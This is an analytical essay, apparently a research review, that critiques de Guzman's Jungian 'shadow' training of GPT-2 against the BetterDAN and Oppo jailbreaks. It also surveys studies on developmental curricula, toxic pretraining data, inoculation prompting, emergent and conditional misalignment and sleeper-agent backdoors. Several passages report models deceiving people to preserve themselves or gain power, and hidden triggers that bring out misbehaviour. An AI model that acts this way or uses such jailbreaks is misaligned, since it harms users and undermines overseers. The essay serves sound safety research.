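De Guzman looked for an explanation in the models' replies to BetterDAN near zero temperature. Both models refused. Version 3 wrote that helping someone to kill would violate its "ethical alignment" and have "severe consequences", while version 7 mentioned only its "ethical code". De Guzman speculated that mentioning consequences made a stronger argument, and that this somehow led to the higher defence rate. According to a 2026 retelling of the experiment on his website, the two phrases show the difference between internalised ethics and rule-following, exactly as Jung's theory predicts.

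One reply from each model is far too little evidence for that conclusion. The wording is also ambiguous. If the severe consequences are punishments, version 3's reasoning was at the bottom of Kohlberg's scale.

According to the retelling, version 3 also took control of the conversation during the Oppo attack by producing its own follow-up questions. But in the replies de Guzman printed, version 7 produces more of these questions than version 3.

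### Two kinds of chance

Because both models choose their words partly at random, another batch of replies would give somewhat different defence rates. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary. For BetterDAN it is:

√(0.688 × 0.312/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) ≈ 0.041

The gap of 16.8 percentage points is about four times its standard error of 4.1 points. If the two models had the same defence rate, chance variation in their replies would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand comparisons.

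The Oppo result is at least as clear. *GPT2XL_RLLMv3 vs. BetterDAN, AI Machiavelli & Oppo Jailbreaks* gives no count for the 33.4%, but it matches 167 of 500, and de Guzman used batches of 500 for his other attacks on version 3. If this batch was also 500, the gap of 18.9 points has a standard error of 3.3 points and is nearly six times that size. Chance variation in the replies is very unlikely to explain either drop. These figures assume that de Guzman judged both batches by the same standard.

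They also leave out the randomness in training. Training normally involves random choices, such as the order of the stories within a dataset, so retraining version 3 on the same files could produce a slightly different model. Small differences could grow over ten successive rounds. De Guzman reported one training run of each version.

It is possible to work out how large this variation would have to be to undermine the result. Let s be the typical amount, in percentage points, by which the defence rate changes when someone repeats the same training. Both models contribute some of this luck, so the uncertainty in the BetterDAN gap becomes:

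√(4.1² + 2s²)

If s is 5.2 points, the uncertainty is 8.4 points, or half the gap, which is about where researchers usually stop treating a difference as clear. De Guzman did not measure s, but 5 points would not be surprising for a small model after ten rounds of training. The drop on the Oppo prompt adds little evidence because it comes from the same two models. If version 7 was an unlucky run, it could easily do badly on both prompts.

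For the side project *GPT2XL_RLLMv10-wd-001,003,010*, a collection of models from spring 2024, de Guzman changed only the weight decay in the last round of version 10 and noted that "all these attempts failed". He gave no figures, and he may have meant only that the models did not improve. If he meant that they lost their defences, the method is so sensitive that a purely technical setting could do as much damage as moving the shadow stories.

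The same page lists collections up to version 20, so versions 3, 7 and 10 are a small selection. Anyone who trains that many variants will find some large differences by chance.

### Testing order is not testing content

If the drop is real and would survive repeated training, it shows that order matters. It doesn't show whether the shadow matters, and the BetterDAN results are only half of the results needed to test that.

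| Stories | In positions 1 and 2 | In positions 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and shadow integration | 68.8% | 52% |
| Generic AI stories of the same length and style | Not run | Not run |

Comparing models along a row tests the effect of order, and comparing them down a column tests the effect of content. De Guzman could not test content because he had no models in the second row. Both of his models were trained on all the shadow stories, so any benefit the stories provide regardless of position cancels out when the two are compared.

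He could have run the second row with stories about an AI that gradually learns to repair a faulty power station. If moving those stories had also caused a drop of about 17 points, the shadow would have nothing to do with the drop. If moving them had caused no drop, he would have a good reason to think that the shadow stories were special. He would still want the left-hand column, because the power-station stories might give a defence rate of 69% in either position, in which case the Jungian content would not have improved version 3's result.

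Moving the two shadow files, which hold about 2.7 megabytes of text, also meant moving other stories. To make room, de Guzman moved the chaos stories and the stories about the feminine side two places earlier. Those come to about 3.4 megabytes even without the stories about the masculine side, so he moved more text from other datasets than from the shadow datasets. Version 7 may have done worse because stories about a malfunctioning AI and chaos make a poor start.

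An even simpler possibility is that version 7 retained more of what it learned from X1, a set of 500 stories in which an AI becomes evil. Later training often weakens what a model learned earlier, and X1 was followed by nine more rounds of training in version 3 but only six in version 7. If so, the shadow stories do harm, and putting them first limits the damage. De Guzman believed nearly the opposite, but this explanation fits his numbers for version 7 just as well.

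Version 7 resisted attacks less well, and de Guzman concluded that the shadow stories matter and belong at the beginning. If it had resisted them better, he could have concluded that they matter and belong near the end. Only two equal results would have counted against the broad claim that the shadow is important, so Popper's complaint applies to that claim. It doesn't apply to de Guzman's narrower prediction about which model would resist attacks better, which could be tested and turned out to be wrong.

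Version 7 does count against one rival explanation, that the three question-and-answer datasets produced the whole defence. Those datasets came last in both versions, so if only they mattered, rearranging the stories before them should have made no difference. If the drop is more than chance variation between training runs, the stories affected the finished model in some way, though not necessarily through their Jungian content.

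### Version 10: more shadow stories

De Guzman next moved the shadow stories back to the beginning and added 167 stories to the original 500. He did not change the other nine datasets or the training settings. The first dataset grew by about 28%, according to the file sizes in *GPT2XL_RLLMv10-1* and its version 7 counterpart. This is closer to a test of content than version 7 was, because versions 3 and 10 were trained on different text.

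Version 10 defended against 135 of 200 BetterDAN attempts, or 67.5%. De Guzman compared this with 67.8%, version 3's average over three attacks. A closer comparison is version 3's 68.8% on BetterDAN alone, which is 1.3 points higher than version 10's result, with a standard error of 3.9 points. The extra stories made no detectable difference, but with so few replies, the data would also fit a loss of 9 points or a gain of 6.

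With the reworded Oppo prompt, version 10, the model defended against 115 of 200 attempts (57.5%), compared with 33.4% for version 3. This gain of 24.1 points is about six times its standard error. On the puzzle about the mislabelled bag of popcorn, the model answered correctly in 147 of 200 attempts (73.5%) with version 10, practically the same as the 72% with version 3.

De Guzman thought the extra stories had reduced the range of offensive replies the model might give without changing anything else. He concluded that adding shadow stories was not enough and that he should also add stories of shadow integration. He was somewhat encouraged that a third more stories about an evil AI had not made the model worse on any of these tests. He studied version 10 less thoroughly than the earlier versions because by then he preferred to train new models faster.

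The gain on the Oppo prompt is the best evidence in either experiment that the shadow stories help. But de Guzman did not train a model with 167 extra stories on another subject, which might have produced the same gain. The three versions' defense rates on this prompt were 14.5%, 33.4% and 57.5%, so adding 167 stories changed the rate by more than moving five datasets did. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a small addition at the start of training, with nine rounds still to come. It seems at least as likely that results on this prompt vary widely between training runs.

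The gain also fits poorly with the Jungian account. All the new stories were about an AI becoming evil, and de Guzman added none in which it gains control of itself. In Jung's theory, people benefit from acknowledging and working on the shadow, so adding shadow stories without more integration stories should not have helped much. A Jungian could answer that the original integration stories were enough for the extra shadow stories too, but then it is hard to see why the BetterDAN result did not improve.

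The 2026 retelling of version 10 relies instead on the unchanged BetterDAN result. It says that exposure to the shadow is necessary but not sufficient, and that this "maps precisely" onto Jungian psychology. De Guzman kept the shadow stories in every version he compared, but showing that exposure is necessary would require removing them. He had only proposed adding integration stories, which would be needed to show that integration supplies what is missing.

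### "Causally responsible"

*Research*, the index page for these retellings, lists version 7 as "the causal experiment". The retelling itself states that version 7 proves the shadow layers are "causally responsible" for the defence and that this is "no longer speculation". It cites no later experiment.

De Guzman had been more careful at the time. He wrote in February 2024 that order was crucial and that the two shadow datasets seemed instrumental in strengthening or weakening the defence. In his version 10 report, he said he had "partly concluded" this. A year after version 7, he still wrote in *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* that the reasons for the improvement "aren't fully understood".

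The retelling argues that the shadow stories must be the cause because only their position changed. But other datasets also moved, and changing the stories' position does not test the effect of the stories themselves. Similarly, a trial could show that patients do better when they take a medicine before meals instead of after them, but it would not show that the medicine works better than a sugar pill.

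The order of training data can matter in ordinary fine-tuning. A companion retelling claims that it would not, and concludes that the model must be developing in something like the way a child does. To see how order can matter, suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Training on dataset A moves the weight halfway towards 1, and training on dataset B moves it halfway towards 0. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. Training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then takes it to 0.5.

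Another of de Guzman's models also makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the shadow. He published a variant called RLLMv3-7.1, in which he "swapped truth dataset to Q&A", and noted that it "failed at jailbreaks". The collection for this variant includes *RLLMv3.2 3* and *RLLMv3.2 5*, which are version 3 after three and five rounds of training, but not *RLLMv3.2 7*, the same model after seven rounds. The variant therefore seems to have shared at least the first five rounds with version 3 and diverged soon afterwards.

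If so, the variant had the shadow stories first and the integration stories second, as in version 3, and still failed, so the early shadow stories would not have been enough by themselves. The variant does not fit the rival explanation neatly either, because a model with an additional question-and-answer dataset should have been good at refusing. De Guzman gave no defence rate for the variant, so "failed" could mean anything from a small drop to a complete collapse.

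De Guzman's experiments were nevertheless better than many informal tests of this kind. He made a definite prediction for version 7, reported that it was wrong and changed his view about where the shadow stories belong. He kept the total amount of training text the same in versions 3 and 7, so a difference in amount can't explain the drop. He also published the data, code and models for both versions, so others can check his work.

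The most useful check would be to train version 3 several more times on the same files, changing only the random seed, which determines the shuffling and other random choices. If the new runs all defended against BetterDAN close to 69% of the time, the version 7 result would be hard to dismiss. If they ranged from 50% to 75%, order might have no effect.

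## Training in the order of human development

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. Developers of language models usually shuffle the pretraining text, so texts for children do not reliably come before texts for adults. De Guzman's ten ordered datasets departed slightly from this practice. Other researchers want to go further and arrange a model's whole moral education in stages.

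Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose training a model first on simple definitions of honesty, then on historical cases of corruption, and finally on ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They compare this to a child learning to count before studying advanced mathematics. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *building morally serious intelligence*, proposes a similar progression from basic categories such as harm and deception to a stable moral character. Both works argue for their approach but don't test it in experiments.

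A follow-up, *Formal Raising* by Drechsler and Plump (2026), adds a program that compares possible actions using a ranked list of ethical rules. Protecting life outranks telling the truth, so when an attacker asks where somebody is, the program prefers to lie. Someone still has to tell the program which actions are lies and which endanger life, and the worked examples don't involve a language model.

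### What the stage theories predict

A curriculum based on Piaget's theory would put text about concrete objects before abstract argument. According to EBSCO's *Moral Development*, he thought children first follow the rules of authorities and later develop their own principles of fairness. A curriculum based on Erikson's theory would start with trust, perhaps with stories about an AI that can rely on its developers, and cover independence and purpose later.

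Kohlberg's theory gives the most detailed order for moral training. In his first two stages, people reason from punishment and self-interest. In the next two they appeal to other people's expectations and the law, and in the last two to abstract principles. He held that nobody skips a stage, because each depends on the one before. If this applied to language models, a model trained only on stories about abstract principles would learn less from them than one first trained on stories about punishment and rules.

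AI researchers call any deliberate ordering of training data a curriculum. Ordering data by human development is a stronger idea than ordering it from easy to hard, which needs no theory of childhood, but the two are easy to confuse. Piaget's and Kohlberg's stages both run roughly from easy to hard, so if a model trained in either order did well, the human stages might have nothing to do with it.

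Erikson's stages would make a cleaner test than Kohlberg's, because a story about trust need not be simpler than a story about old age. With Kohlberg's stages, a researcher could write all the stories with similar vocabulary and sentence length, then train another model on the same stories sorted by length instead of stage. If that model did just as well, ordering the stories by stage would have added nothing.

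### Children's conversations in three orders

The best controlled test of developmental order concerns language rather than morals. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of real conversations between children and their caregivers. The English part has about 29 million words and records each child's age almost to the day. They also had GPT-4 write a dataset of similar size, with conversations involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15.

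They trained models on each dataset in three orders (youngest to oldest, oldest to youngest, and random), with three runs per order. The main test uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measures how often the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.

| Training text | Youngest first | Oldest first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 75.6% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
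| Conversations by GPT-4 | 78.2% | 77.7% | 79.5% |

On the real conversations, the order in which children hear speech did worst. Runs within each order varied by more than a point, so the 2-point gap could well be chance, but it doesn't support the developmental order. A test of word meaning also showed practically no difference between the orders. Feng and colleagues concluded that the order of the conversations had a negligible effect.

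The choice of text mattered more than presenting it in order of age, which did not help the model. With ordinary training, the model scored 78.3% after training on the real conversations, 81.0% on film and television subtitles and 82.9% on a mixture that included storybooks and Wikipedia. Shuffling the sentences within each real conversation lowered the scores somewhat, especially on word meaning, so the model did benefit from conversations that made sense.

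The experiment has limits. About 90% of the real conversations involve children between 2 and 5, which leaves out most of development. *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* found that the grammar in CHILDES does not differ strongly by age, so sorting it by age hardly sorts it by difficulty. The GPT-4 conversations cover a wider range of ages, but order made no clear difference there either. Feng and colleagues also repeated each age group many times before moving to the next, which is not how children hear language. When they trained a second type of model, RoBERTa, this way, it barely learned anything in any order.

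### What the BabyLM competitions found

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter while growing up. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first competition in 2023, reports that 13 teams, or 41.9% of the total, tried a curriculum. Most of them got no consistent improvement across the tests.

Two years later, curricula were still the most popular approach. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best results again came from changes to the models' architecture or to what they learned to predict. The teams differed in many ways at once, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. Still, if ordering the training data well made a large difference, one of these teams would probably have found a good order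 by now.

Smaller benefits are possible. In a Chinese version of the competition, the winner of the language-understanding track used a four-stage curriculum, training on sequences of at most 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, and finally on full-length text. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports an average score of 60.99, compared with 59.70 for an otherwise similar model. This 1.3-point gain is evidence for training on short sequences before long ones, but the stages are only limits on length, so the result does not test Piaget's theory.

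Timing can also matter in safety training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the text sources and safety measures the same but introduced the measures at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often made the model most robust, and the advantage was clearest after further harmless fine-tuning. When the model generated text with a method designed to favour safe answers, starting at the beginning worked better. These results only partly support Aydin and colleagues, who want developers to build in values from the first token. The results also show that timing can change a model's safety even when the experiment makes no use of child psychology.

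### How forgetting can look like development

Even a large effect of order could be ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses behaviour it learned earlier when it trains on new data. The training penalty counts only errors on the current text, so nothing in the procedure protects an older behaviour if reducing those errors changes the weights that behaviour depends on.

Models can forget safety training too. According to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), several studies have found that later training can quickly weaken or reverse it. The most recent dataset therefore tends to have an outsized influence, which is called a recency effect.

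This can mislead a researcher who is testing a stage theory. Suppose the researcher has two sets of stories based on Kohlberg's stages. An AI behaves well in the punishment stories because it fears being switched off, and in the principle stories because it respects people's rights. The researcher measures how often the model appeals to principles when it explains a decision. Before training, it does so half the time.

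Now assume that training involves no development. Each round just moves the model four fifths of the way towards the current dataset's figure, which is 0% for the punishment stories and 100% for the principle stories.

| Training | After the first round | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, then principle | 10% | 82% |
| Principle, then punishment | 90% | 18% |
| Both sets shuffled together | 50% | 50% |
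| Principle stories only | 90% | 90% |

Kohlberg's order scores 64 points higher than the reversed order and 32 points higher than the shuffled order. The whole advantage comes from putting the most desirable stories last, so it isn't evidence for his theory. A shuffled control is necessary, but it isn't enough to detect this problem.

The last row tests whether the early stages prepare a model for the later ones. If they do, training on the punishment stories first should make the principle stories more effective. In this example it makes them less effective, and the model does best without the first stage. In a real experiment, the model that skips the first stage would train on neutral text of the same length instead, so that both models train equally long.

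Researchers can also reduce forgetting by mixing some of the earlier data into later training, a technique called replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting but cannot eliminate it, because a model's capacity is limited. If the advantage of Kohlberg's order vanished with replay, recency would be the likely cause. Replay could also test whether recency explains the weaker defences of de Guzman's version 7.

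### Training on Kohlberg's highest stage

No published study appears to have trained a language model for alignment on texts ordered by a stage theory and compared it with a model trained on the same texts in shuffled order. *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (Endo, 2026) comes closest. Its experiment uses Kohlberg's theory but has no sequence of stages.

Endo had GPT-4o write 50 moral dilemmas and collected several models' normal answers to them. These answers were then rewritten to fit Stage 6, the stage of universal ethical principles. He fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers, then trained them to prefer these to their original ones. Two expert reviewers scored the models on 20 new dilemmas. Every model's average score rose, from between 4.5 and 5.1 before training to between 5.6 and 6.0 after.

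Their behaviour did not improve to match. In a second test, 40 prompts gave the model a role in which it was allowed to deceive people to preserve itself or gain power. GPT-4o's rate of deceptive answers fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese and from 45% to 22.5% in English. The larger Llama 3 model still gave deceptive answers to 87.5% of the prompts after training, although its moral reasoning now scored 5.6. For the larger Qwen3 model, the rate rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, which could be chance with so few prompts. Some of its answers used the language of universal ethics to justify seeking power.

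Endo suspects that training changed GPT-4o more deeply because he used OpenAI's own service, whereas he trained the other models with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. He may be right, but the models also differ in many other ways. He trained no comparison models on Stage 4 answers, or on well-written answers that ignored Kohlberg, so even GPT-4o's improvement can't be credited to Stage 6. Another reason for caution is that one item in the paper's bibliography carries the note "Plausible entry constructed based on the user's text", which suggests that a language model made it up.

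### Why a high stage score may be rhetoric

Kohlberg's scale measures how people justify their decisions. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Someone who says Heinz should not steal it because he will go to prison is reasoning at Stage 1. Someone who says that a life matters more than property is reasoning at a much higher stage. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg was mainly interested in the reasons behind the answer. Kohlberg also had other judges independently score a sample of the interviews to check that the scores agreed.

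Language models score very high on this scale. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other language models assign a stage to each answer.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | about 20% |

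Even the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, averaged 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that alignment training has taught the models to sound morally mature without the development that such language normally reflects in people. Their explanation is plausible because human raters tend to reward answers that mention dignity and rights, and a model can learn such phrases as easily as de Guzman's GPT-2 learned "activate oath".

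Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Each model scored about the same on every dilemma, which they treat as a sign of empty rhetoric, but a person with settled principles might also score consistently. They also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. But Kohlberg scored the reasons, not the choices, and a person can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it with reasons from any stage.

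Kasat and colleagues concede that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what alignment training rewards. They reply that a model specialised for programming, which had less moral training, used fewer moral terms and scored lower. But in their results that model averaged 5.33, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and a general-purpose model of similar size from the same family (5.00). The judges were also language models with alignment training, so they may have favoured the phrases that this training rewards.

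Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, avoided that last problem by using human judges. They gave 88 classroom dilemmas to 14 models playing a teacher, and nine experts sorted each answer into one of Kohlberg's three levels. Models with stronger reasoning tended to reach higher levels. In a separate test, the researchers told the models to reply to a student as a teacher with a flaw, such as laziness or offensiveness. The models with stronger reasoning were more likely to produce harmful replies.

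Part of the reason may be that better models follow instructions more faithfully, including instructions to play a bad teacher. Even then, a stage score would be a poor guide to behaviour. It would be especially poor for judging training on Kohlberg's stages, because the training stories would teach the model the phrases that earn a high score.

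## Harmful examples in training data, with and without Jung

De Guzman came to believe that a model has to know about harm to avoid it. This is the easiest part of the shadow idea to test, because a researcher can train one model with harmful content and another without it, then compare them. Several teams have run experiments of this kind without using Jung. Their results are relevant to a newer Jungian proposal that has not itself been tested in an experiment.

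### Shadow integration as a design principle

In 2026 a LessWrong contributor proposed shadow integration as a design principle for training data. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks such as rephrasing or role-play can bring the harmful behaviour back. The author infers that training suppressed the behaviour but left the patterns behind it in the weights, and cites Anthropic's 2024 experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, as evidence. After extensive safety training, these models behaved well until the trigger appeared.

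As a remedy, the author proposes a new kind of first-person account, in which a mind is drawn to a destructive line of reasoning, recognises it as a trap and thinks its way out. For example, an AI might reason that it can finish its task only if nobody switches it off, notice that this logic would justify almost anything, and stop. Ordinary stories about rogue AIs would not serve this purpose, because they describe the danger from outside and don't show the AI recognising the trap. De Guzman's GPT-2 stories put the AI's corruption in one dataset and its recovery in the next, whereas this author wants both in the same passage.

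The main argument is an analogy with the immune system. Young T-cells, a type of white blood cell, encounter samples of the body's own proteins in an organ called the thymus, and those that react too strongly die. The author takes this to show that the body learns a threat and the right response together, and adds that drugs that suppress the immune system leave a patient more vulnerable. But the thymus is a poor example. The proteins there are the body's own, so the process selects cells that leave the body alone, and these cells can later recognise viruses the body has never met. A vaccine would fit the argument better, and two of the author's other examples already do. Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people resist a persuasive argument better if they have already met a weak version of it along with a rebuttal. Companies also send staff fake phishing emails and explain the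 warning signs to anyone who clicks.

A critic could object that repression in Jung's sense requires a self with a motive for pushing things away, which a model may not have. The author accepts this but answers that only the structure has to transfer. On this view, Jung noticed something true of any adaptive system that must stay stable while dealing with threatening information. This answer makes the proposal more plausible but leaves Jung with less to contribute, because if phishing drills have the same structure, an engineer who had never heard of the shadow could have made the same proposal.

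The author also predicts how the models' internal activity should differ during a jailbreak. A conventionally trained model should show strong activity in the parts that represent power-seeking and little in the parts that would correct it, while a model trained on the new accounts should show activity in both at once. Jailbreaks should therefore work less well on the second model, and a trigger that activates a hidden behaviour should also activate the model's recognition of it. Unlike most Jungian claims about AI, this hypothesis has a clear condition for rejection. The author says it is wrong if the activations look the same under both kinds of training.

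The author warns that integration can backfire, as the immune system does when it attacks the body in autoimmune disease or when some antibodies make a second infection worse than the first. A model might learn the temptation in these accounts better than the recognition. Only an experiment could show which it learns better, and the proposal reports none.

### Toxic posts in pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested the crudest form of exposure. They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. For other versions, they added enough posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to make up 5% to 25% of the text. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

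They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from the direction that represents toxicity as the model generates text. Software scored the toxicity of the resulting text from 0 to 100.

| Method | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
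| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on the 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment then worked better on it. With steering, the benefit was greatest when the posts made up about 10% of the training data, and shrank at higher shares.

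The 4chan model has a real advantage, but the last row overstates it, because strong steering also made that model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average penalty per token rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model under strong steering and 2.60 for the clean model without steering. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under weak steering and the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and had a lower penalty (2.65 against 2.88). On a second set of prompts, the clean model needed medium steering to match the weakly steered 4chan model's toxicity, and this raised its penalty to 2.72.

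Li and colleagues explain it by how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1. If the vectors for toxicity and slang are 60 degrees apart, their overlap is 0.5, so pushing the model one step away from toxicity also pushes it half a step away from slang. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled with the others as the researchers added more examples of it. Simple classifiers applied to Olmo-1B's activations detected toxic text slightly better when the model's training data included 4chan posts. This explanation doesn't depend on Jung's idea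 of the shadow, and it should apply equally to any rare concept that a developer wants to remove.

The experiment had no control condition with the same amount of harmless forum posts. 4chan contains slang, jokes and arguments as well as abuse, and the versions with 4chan also had more text in total. Some of the benefit might have come from informal conversation of any kind.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. In 200 automated attacks on each model, 80% succeeded against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5% respectively. That gap of 7.5 points is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. Exposure to toxic text gave the researchers a cleaner concept of toxicity to use in steering the model afterwards, but it did not protect the model by itself.

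### Unsafe text with an explanation or a label

The LessWrong author wants the harmful content and its correction to arrive together. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with web pages. They scored each page for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe ones to explain the danger or the history. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag throughout any unsafe passages that remained.

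The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on these mixtures and gave them all the same kind of safety training. After this, hardly any attacks succeeded against any model. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which often weakens earlier safety training, and attacked them again.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
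| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | about 8% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where shielding the model from unsafe text made it slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model could not learn how to respond to patterns it had never seen. But the safest pages also cover fewer subjects, which might have weakened the model in other ways.

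The improvements further down the table have several possible causes. The refusals gave the model direct practice in refusing, as the tenth dataset did in de Guzman's version 3. The tags allowed a new method of generating answers, which looks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Some of the last improvement may come from this search rather than from anything the model learned about harm. Maini and colleagues say that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in their figures the lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points and the refusals by 8.5. They added each ingredient on top of the previous ones, so a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to contribute.

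The timing of the tags made a large difference. When the researchers used them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded. This fits the LessWrong author's view that a late correction leaves the original pattern in place. Maini and colleagues reached a similar view without Jung, writing that "alignment is *not* unlearning". They compare their method to how adults teach children about violence and injustice in a supervised setting, but their experiments don't test that comparison.

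### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Two teams independently found another method and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. Developers can use it when training examples are useful but also show a bad habit. They add an instruction to each example telling the model to show the habit, train the model, and remove the instruction afterwards. The model then shows the habit much less than it would have after ordinary training.

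Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model answered in English when the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may also express hostility towards humans. When they told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, it still learned to write insecure code, but the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared.

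Their explanation follows from the training penalty, −log p. If a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9, and training changes the weights a lot. If an instruction to be evil has already raised the probability to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and training changes them less. Despite its name, inoculation prompting is weak support for the analogy with the immune system, because it works by making the harmful example unsurprising, whereas a vaccine works by provoking a response.

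Both teams tested whether any added instruction would have the same effect. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that resembled a working prompt but did not mention errors in the code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, used irrelevant instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#." These worked much less well than instructions that asked for the bad behaviour. The paper covers four tasks, usually with at least five training runs for each result. In one task, every training example contained cheating code that passed only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

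Irrelevant instructions can also suppress some of what a model would have learned, though. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke repeated seven of these setups, with one training run per result, and irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, had this effect in five. A model can tie what it learns to any fixed phrase in its training examples, and show less of it once the phrase is gone. When Riché and Warncke varied the wording of the inoculation prompt, the useful habits usually came back, but the bad ones often did too. They still think most of the effect is genuine when the method works well. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports this view. In its models of 6.9 billion weights, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and prompts that asked for the bad behaviour worked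 better than placebos.

### Hidden or gone?

An inoculated model may keep the bad behaviour and show it only in certain situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations in *Conditional misalignment*. They tested GPT-4.1 after it was trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Earlier researchers had considered this data safe because the context made the code innocent. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the questions came with a similar remark about preparing a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned.

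Even harmless cues could bring the behaviour out. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. After inoculation, some models gave misaligned answers even when instructions meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers helped, but the exact inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

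The problem matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to solve it by replacing the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, when a user typed the English instruction, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after an existing form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new one. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the harmful behaviour where users can't reach it, rather than deleting it.

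Their method failed on harassment and on sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* suggests a reason for the second failure. To stop being sycophantic, a model has to notice the user's mistake and correct it, and inoculated models rarely did. The LessWrong author would call this suppression without recognition. The example fits that distinction well, but nobody has shown that first-person accounts of temptation would teach a model to spot a wrong answer in arithmetic.

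### When removing harmful text works

Filtering can also make a model safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining gave models safeguards that resisted tampering. It contrasts this with toxicity, where filtering had not offered lasting protection, and suggests that a model needs precise knowledge to help with a biological weapon but not to insult somebody. A jailbreak can therefore extract little help with such a weapon from a model that has never read the relevant biology.

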